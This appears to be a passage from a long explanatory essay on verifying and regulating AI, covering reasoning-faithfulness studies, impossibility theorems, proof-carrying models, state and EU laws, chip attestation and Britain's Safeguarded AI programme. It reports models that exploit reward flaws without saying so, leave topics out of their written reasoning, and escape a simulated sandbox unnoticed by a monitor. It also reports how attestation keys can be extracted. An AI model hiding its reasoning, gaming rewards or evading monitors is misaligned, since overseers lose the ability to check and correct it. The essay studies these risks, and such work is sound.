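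Models trained to reason at length did better, but they still usually failed to mention the hints they used. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

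However, these hints were simple enough that a model may not have needed to write anything down to follow them. METR found in 2025 that when a hint required complicated reasoning, models almost always wrote that reasoning out. Written reasoning is therefore a better guide to what a model is doing when the task is too hard to do without it.

By that standard, more capable models will be harder to follow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how far people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that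 some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. If the same holds outside mathematics, a model could now work out a fairly elaborate plan without any of it appearing in the text it writes.

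Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

In another test, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. A monitor checked the models' actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one in six of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But it would still be risky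 to rely on written reasoning as the main explanation of a system more capable than these.

### Why no checker can judge every program

Some researchers argue that the limits of proof make it impossible to verify a very general system. They usually start from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in the 1950s. It shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

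The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose that a checker could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones. Assume that a program that runs forever and does nothing is safe, and choose any unsafe program *U*. To find out whether some program *H* ever stops, write a new program that

1. runs *H* and ignores the result
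2. then does whatever *U* does.

If *H* never stops, the new program never reaches the second step, so it does nothing and is safe. If *H* does stop, the new program behaves like *U* and is unsafe. The checker's answer would therefore settle whether *H* stops. Since no algorithm can do that for every *H*, no such checker exists. (If doing nothing counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of *U*.)

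Rice's theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, as the seL4 proofs show. It also allows a checker that accepts only programs that come with a proof. Such a checker will reject some safe programs, but it never has to accept an unsafe one.

### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a result about the AI system itself, using strict definitions:

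- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

"Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence" proves that no system can be all three, where a safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one people assume is safe, and a generally intelligent system always matches or exceeds human ability. In the simplest version of the proof, a system *A* judges whether programs always stop. A program *G* asks *A* whether *G* always stops, then loops forever if *A* answers yes and stops otherwise. A yes would be false, so if *A* is safe, it never answers yes and *G* always stops. People who trust *A* can work out that *G* always stops, but *A* can't give that answer, so it doesn't match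 human ability.

If *A* answered yes, it would be wrong, because *G* would then loop forever. A safe system never makes a false claim, so *A* doesn't answer yes, and *G* stops. Anyone who trusts *A* can use this argument to prove that *G* stops, but *A* can never give that answer. A person can therefore solve a problem that *A* can't, so *A* is not an AGI.

The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on whether a capable system can be safe in practice. A system fails this definition of AGI if there is one question it can't answer, including a trick question about itself. A second AI system that trusted *A* could easily solve the puzzle, though there would be a different puzzle it couldn't solve. "Safe" here means that a system never makes a false claim, so a safe system could still cut off a hospital's electricity. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions might allow all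 three properties together.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, asks whether a verifier can certify every acceptable action. Hasan combines an input, the system's output and the safety policy into a single string *x*. P(*x*) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(*x*), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of *x*, is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. A verifier is a set of axioms and rules that never proves anything false and whose proofs a computer can list. The theorem states that for any such verifier, once *n* is large enough, there is no proof of any statement of the form

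P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*

Suppose the verifier's rules allowed a proof that no program of length *n* or less can print some specific *x*. A short program could search all the proofs until it found one for a statement of this form, and then print the *x* in it. This program only has to contain the verifier's rules and the number *n*, so its length is a constant plus roughly log *n*. For large *n* that is less than *n*, which contradicts the statement proved.

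The theorem Hasan relies on rules out only proofs that an action is both compliant and complex, so it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant actions above some level of complexity. Suppose a policy requires every setting in a plan to be below 20 megawatts. A plan with a million random settings below that limit is extremely complex, but a computer can prove that it complies by checking each setting. Hasan's sensible recommendation to attach a proof of compliance to each output works only if such proofs exist.

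### What verifiable design gives up

One reply to all these results is that engineers can choose to build only systems they know how to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary programs. Gabriel Melo and colleagues made this argument in 2025. They proposed that developers build AI from components they have already proved to be aligned, and require it always to stop after a finite number of steps.

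Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can verify a fixed, finite system in principle, though this may take impossibly long. But the paper defines an AGI as a system that can run any computation and keep rewriting itself without limit. It defines an alignment property as a set of acceptable behaviours and uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can always tell whether a certified system will still have the property after its next change. Such lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and Gumbau Mezquita no longer counts that system as general.

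A gatekeeper could instead block any change that doesn't come with a new proof of safety. The system could keep improving, but only in ways it could prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the methods that sacrifice something, and this one would sacrifice some harmless improvements. That seems acceptable for a dangerous system. The theorem rules out certifying every possible future in advance, but a regulator doesn't need to do that.

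Requiring every program to stop also rules out some calculations that always stop. Suppose we number the programs in a language where every program stops 1, 2, 3 and so on. A calculation that takes a number *n*, runs program *n* on the input *n*, and adds 1 to the result will always stop. But its result differs from that of program *n* on the input *n*, so nobody can write it in that language. Engineers would rarely need such calculations. They would lose much more by giving up systems that nobody yet knows how to verify, including every large language model.

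### Models that prove their answers

One way to keep a powerful network is to train it to prove its answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the largest whole number that divides two others, and to convince a simple verifier that its answer was right. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The verifier can confirm that 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. To show that no larger number does, the model supplies the equation

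212 − 159 = 53

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so it can't be larger than 53.

The best version of the model proved about 96% of its answers. The verifier rejects any answer without a valid proof, so the other 4% don't threaten safety. This protection doesn't depend on how the model works or how capable it is.

In theory, the method could extend much further. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a fast verifier can check an all-powerful prover's answer by asking random questions, with only a tiny chance of accepting a wrong answer. This works for any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if finding the answer would take far too long. But the problem must have a precisely defined right answer, which a question such as "Will this policy make people better off?" lacks.

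### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions without having any goals. It has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. The system could help scientists with research, or act as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high.

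Suppose the Scientist AI gives 90% probability to a theory on which a plan has a one-in-100,000 chance of injuring someone, and 10% to a theory on which the chance is 20%. The overall risk is about 2%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the plan. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would approve the plan.

To guard a very capable agent, the Scientist AI would need to foresee nearly everything the agent could foresee. The examiner would then be another AI that people can't fully check. Gumbau Mezquita similarly objects to having one AGI supervise another, because the supervisor also needs supervision. Bengio answers that a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone. That is a good reason to try to build one, but nobody has shown that training can reliably produce such a system at that level of ability.

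### Knowledge as code

Tegmark conjectures that smarter networks can express a larger fraction of their knowledge as code. If he is right, this would be less of a problem, because people could replace more of a network's work with verified software as the network became more capable.

The Riemann proof offers some support, because Claude helped turn a discovery at the edge of human knowledge into code that anyone can check. But the code contains only the result of Claude's ability. Nobody could use those 17 million lines to prove the next conjecture, so mathematicians still need the network.

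Expressing a growing fraction of a network's knowledge as code may also not be enough. Suppose one network has learned 100 things and can express 20% of them as code, while its successor has learned 1,000 and can express 60%. The number of things not expressed as code would rise from 80 to 400. People might therefore rely on unverified knowledge more than ever, even if Tegmark is right.

### The range Ammann has in mind

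Ammann makes a narrower claim for Guaranteed Safe AI. She intends it for systems above the level at which AI could significantly help someone cause large-scale harm, but below the level at which it could discover and exploit new physics purely by computation. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a system in this range might be unsafe even to talk to, because it could manipulate people. It might also copy itself to other computers, or do research to improve itself without human help.

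The upper limit makes sense because a proof covers only the physics in its world model. Rowhammer defeated proofs about computer memory through a physical effect that engineers could have included in the model. A system beyond Ammann's range might use an effect no scientist knows about, and a better checker or a longer proof would not help.

Even within the range, people have to understand the world model. Ammann doesn't want AI to write it alone, because an AI system could make mistakes or shape the model to serve its own aims. Inspectors could then check plans they could never have devised, but only in areas they understand well enough to tell whether the model is right.

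## Whether governments can require explanation or proof, and check it

An inspector who finds a flaw in an AI system's world model can keep the system off the market only if a law gives her that power. Anyone proposing such a law must decide who has to show what, about which systems, and to whom.

### Certificates, locked chips and compulsory explanations

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would regulate AI much as governments regulate aircraft and medicines. In *AI Governance Day*, a report from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, he is quoted as saying that an aeroplane needs an airworthiness certificate before anyone can sell it, and a medicine has to go through extensive clinical trials. He argued in testimony to the US Senate in July 2023 that providers should likewise have to show that an AI system meets specified safety criteria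 (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell, 2023). He would keep this requirement even if providers could not meet it.

Deciding which systems to cover was harder. Russell conceded that nobody could yet write a rule prohibiting only the systems that pose an existential risk. He therefore proposed basic requirements for every AI system, along with licences for providers, a register of systems and possibly of large training runs, and a new federal agency that could change the rules without waiting for Congress. He didn't think licensing had to be onerous, since American restaurants need about ten permits each and some 50,000 new restaurants still open every year.

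In December 2023, Stuart Russell told senators that "safe" was too poorly defined to serve as a requirement (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell, 2023). He said regulators could at least demand proofs that a system will not cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. A system that crossed one would have to come off the market immediately.

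Compliance with some of these red lines is much easier to prove than with others. Engineers can verify the software that controls a model's network connections, which would help show that the model can't copy itself elsewhere. Nobody has a comparable specification for defamation, because whether a sentence defames someone depends on facts about that person as well as on the words, so a developer could offer only test results. Russell seems to have expected some of this, since he thought the rules would be useful partly because they would push developers to research how to make AI predictable. He wanted governments to mandate provably safe AI only once it exists. In January 2026 he still said that companies must prove their systems safe and beneficial, and still conceded, in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), that "safe" is harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

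Tegmark and Omohundro also put the burden on whoever sells or deploys the system, but they would leave enforcement to their proof-checking hardware, which would be compulsory above a certain level of computing power. Their scheme is less like drug approval than they suggest. A drug regulator can approve a toxic medicine because the cancer it treats is worse, but a chip can only check a program against a specification, so people would have to make every such trade-off beforehand.

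The blogger Peter McCluskey has suggested requiring artificial general intelligence to be explainable, as an alternative to pausing AI development. Developers would have to show what makes a system change its answer, by altering a feature of the input and seeing what happens. If a system classifies a plant as a bush rather than a tree, for example, they might alter the plant's height. They would probably have help from a specialised and well-vetted AI.

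Suppose instead that someone asks the system whether it plans to take over the world. Rewording the question would explain little, so McCluskey would look inside the system for its estimate of whether a takeover would succeed, alter that estimate, and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's researchers do something similar when they weaken a model's representation of being tested. McCluskey worries that a model convinced it could conquer the world might try, though he thinks it safer for that to happen during a test than unexpectedly.

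He leaves the details of enforcement to regulators, expects endless disputes about whether an explanation is good enough, and endorses his own proposal only weakly. His best argument is that the requirement would be harder to meet for systems that use concepts foreign to people, so even a law with gaps would push developers towards systems that people can hope to understand. But this works only if regulators can tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. If they can't, the easiest way to comply is to make the explanations sound better.

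### What developers have to do now

As of 4 November 2026, the United States had no federal law setting general rules for private AI systems, according to a Taiwanese news report (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*). Several states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) reports that an Illinois law will take effect in 2027. In Europe, the AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

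| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the most duties | All those above the threshold | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or less if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
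| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Training a network takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ operations. With half as much text, the European law would still cover it, but the two American laws would not. Legislators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be.

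Under the European rules, developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. New York has similar requirements and also requires developers to register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the risks covered include a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, for example by evading its developer's control.

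None of the three laws requires developers to understand how a model produces its outputs or to formally prove anything about it. The European documentation must cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, which developers know before training begins. In California, the framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the method. The EU's voluntary code of practice mentions techniques that give high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees, but only as one of several examples of safety measures.

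Explanation could still become compulsory without a new law. The AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so if inspecting a model's internals became standard practice, a developer that didn't do it might be in breach. A large developer in California must follow its own framework, so a promise in the framework to inspect each model's internals is binding. But the developer can withdraw the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

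California's law already gives developers one reason to want better tools for detecting deception by their models. A developer must report a model that deceives it, outside a test, to get around its controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and it can do so only if it detects the deception.

New York is building the most substantial checking system of any state. A new office in its financial regulator will oversee developers. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November. A research centre in Binghamton, with $55 million in funding, will independently evaluate advanced systems and help officials review companies' safety frameworks. But 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic,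 Meta and Google would not commit to automatically blocking a release that had failed independent safety tests. The public will also have trouble judging how well the system works, because the state's public records law doesn't cover the incident reports.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that governments should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable, since a stricter law could achieve little today. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) hope that quantitative methods will eventually give assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but judge that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The conference behind that document had more than 100 participants from 11 countries,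 including staff of companies that would have to comply with a stricter law.

They made that judgement in 2025, and AI has since become far better at proving things about software. Nobody has yet proved a similarly broad claim about a frontier model, so a law that required such a proof would in effect ban frontier models. Song and colleagues are more hopeful about proving that AI-written code, or measures to contain a model, meet precise specifications. A government could start by requiring proofs about the software used to contain a model, while accepting tests and other evidence about the model itself.

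### Who decides how safe is safe enough

A quantitative guarantee needs someone to set a number for the largest acceptable risk, which governments already do in other fields. Aviation authorities expect any single kind of failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of sudden accidental death.

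Those regulators could draw on accident records, and most of the people at greatest risk lived under the government that set the limit. Neither would be true of a global catastrophe caused by AI. If a government accepted a one-in-a-million chance per year that a system kills everyone, then with eight billion people alive, that would be an average of 8,000 deaths a year, most of them in countries that had no say in the limit. Someone who also counts the loss of all future generations would find the limit far too loose.

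Tegmark and Omohundro write that society would agree on the standards, but they say little about how, beyond suggesting votes on changes to the rules. They admit that corporations have become increasingly good at capturing their regulators, and that technical safety work won't be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its government.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, treats legitimacy as a research problem. She wants methods that let groups of people deliberate about acceptable risks, and mathematical bargaining rules for combining their preferences. The best-known rule, from the mathematician John Nash, selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains, each measured against what that party would have without an agreement.

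Suppose a hospital and a factory depend on the same power line. A strict limit on the risk of an overload is worth 5 to the hospital and 1 to the factory, a loose limit is worth 1 and 5, and a moderate limit is worth 3 to each. The values add up to 6 for every option, but multiplying them gives 5, 5 and 9. Nash's rule selects the option with the highest product, which is the moderate limit. If the factory pretends that the moderate limit is worth only 1 to it, that product drops to 3 and the rule no longer selects the moderate limit. The rule also doesn't count the interests of people who live next to the gas plant unless someone invites them to take part.

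Ammann wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection." That is a sensible goal, but no formula can settle who counts as affected. Automatic enforcement makes the choice matter more. Legislators can write "reasonable" into a law and leave courts to decide what it means in unforeseen cases, but a chip would apply the original wording even if everyone agreed the result was absurd.

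### Whether the certified system is the one running

Even a perfect certificate is useless if the company runs a different model. One way to connect the two is with a *hash*, a short number calculated from a file that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the file:

1. The regulator's examiners calculate the hash of the approved model, and the regulator signs a certificate containing it.
2. Before running a model, the chip calculates the hash again and refuses to continue unless it matches a signed certificate.
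3. An outsider who wants to check sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the hash, using a secret key stored inside it.

The random number stops the company from replaying an old answer. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a model needs a new certificate after any further training.

Russell proposed starting with a simple check that an authorised producer had signed the software, as many web browsers already do. Later, programs would carry proofs that the hardware could check. Machines would then run only software known to be safe, instead of anything not known to be malicious. He called this a "huge lift" but said software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that run only on the new machines. In Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he again suggested building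 an unremovable lock into chips, because nobody can contain a model once its weights are public.

A hash of the weights covers only part of the system, since a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and surrounding software. The certificate would have to cover all of these, and developers change some of them often. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. A regulator who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question, sometimes without seeing confidential details.

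The secret key is another weak point. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Intel's SGX, which isolates sensitive computations inside a processor, as an existing step towards secure hardware. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract such keys from servers with Intel's protections. Someone with the key can forge proof that a machine is running software that it isn't. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which limits the risk for a customer who trusts the data centre but not for a regulator, because the company under inspection may own the data centre.

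Tegmark and Omohundro knew in 2023 that this problem was unsolved. Ideally, they would like a proof that a device with sensors for temperature, radiation, magnetic fields and so on detects every physically possible attack. The device could erase its keys when it detects tampering, but then a saboteur could disable it by setting off the sensors. They also describe an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip's design. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. To rule out this attack, a regulator would have to secure the factory as well as the data centre.

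Less ambitious hardware checks look more practical. Song and colleagues describe mechanisms that could let the owners of computing hardware see who is running what, where and how much. In 2025 they wrote that work remained to make these mechanisms efficient and fit them into data centres. Counting operations would be enough to enforce the thresholds in the Californian and New York laws, but it would not show that a model was safe. Chips already in use would also need replacing or adapting, and until that happened a developer could run an uncertified model on them.

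### The cost of waiting alone

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that even $50 trillion, about half of the world's annual output, might not be too much to spend on ensuring human survival. The argument makes sense for humanity as a whole, but a single company that paid for verification would bear the entire cost and share the benefit with everyone, including its competitors.

Suppose verification takes six months, and a company that releases a model six months after its rival loses half its customers. If both companies wait, neither loses any. Each might then refuse to wait alone but welcome a law that makes both wait. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have taken roughly this position. He says both want to stop but will do so only if everyone else does. Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional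 commitment to slow down fits this pattern.

Competition is therefore a reason to have a law as well as an obstacle to one, but it is weaker evidence that companies would support a specific bill. An executive can call for a general halt without risking anything while a halt looks unlikely. The companies' answers in New York suggest they are much more cautious about a rule that could block their own next release.

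Russell also argues that safety rules protect an industry from itself. He says the Chernobyl disaster "ended up wiping out the global nuclear industry." That overstates the damage, since nuclear power still supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, but the accident did turn many countries against it. The chief executive of one AI company told Russell that governments won't step in until AI causes a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considered that the best case. McCluskey similarly accepts that a strong explainability law isn't politically possible now, and wants one that would become feasible after some unexpected alarm.

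### Whether states would agree

A national law can make domestic rivals wait, but not foreign ones. Russell thinks an international agreement should be possible because every state has a clear interest in keeping AI under human control. He points to the agreements on nuclear safety and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

Both precedents are easier cases than AI. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, but nobody has a provably safe substitute for a large language model. Under the main treaty on nuclear safety, countries review one another's reports, and no international inspector can shut a reactor down. This peer review is closer to New York's reporting rules than to a chip that won't run.

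The supply of chips is a better reason for optimism. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so an agreement among a small number of countries could cover most of the supply. This advantage will shrink if dangerous models can eventually run on ordinary hardware.

McCluskey argues that China would currently be right to assume that the United States wouldn't enforce an explainability law. If events made Americans eager to enforce one, he expects the same events to convince China. That could happen, but two governments can draw the same lesson from a disaster and still suspect each other of cheating. Song and colleagues argue more modestly that countries could cooperate on risk thresholds and verification methods that give nobody much of an advantage, just as Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing.

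### Britain's £59 million programme

The British government has funded the most direct attempt to make proof a condition of using powerful AI. Its research agency ARIA launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the paper on Guaranteed Safe AI. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted to safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA planned to build a gatekeeper and try it in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials.

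The programme was also meant to help build a political consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a gatekeeper, by showing that AI deployed this way could be both safe and profitable. The demonstrations would offer customers a far less risky alternative to general-purpose chat.

The plan began to change in November 2025, when ARIA was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme and the application deadline was close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, which made specialised AI seem much less worth funding. He told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody, and one of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop. ARIA did stop, and moved the £18 million set aside for the work to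 tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the tools was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send data along dedicated wires but now send it over the internet, which gives attackers a way in. A verified firewall could protect those connections, and nobody would need to agree on an AI policy before installing it.

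In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for uses such as power grids and moved its main demonstrations to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available. The agency now considers that hypothesis false, and a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model that people can use without going through it.

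Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. In her new thesis for the programme, from May 2026, Ammann gave two reasons for the changes: AI had progressed faster than expected, and "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely." The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. It invited teams to build and verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could, and invited others to attack those systems.

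This is significant evidence about whether states will agree, because it comes from people who had good reason to hope they would. It is not evidence against gatekeepers themselves, because ARIA stopped the large-scale trials on physical systems before they could show whether gatekeepers work. ARIA let the smaller projects already under way finish, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

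Verified firewalls also require less government action. A water company can install one without an international treaty, and it will block some attacks whether or not the attacker's AI has a certificate. The drawback is that the developers of that AI no longer have to prove anything. The programme is due to end in late 2027. It may greatly increase what people can verify, but it no longer depends on persuading governments to require verification.
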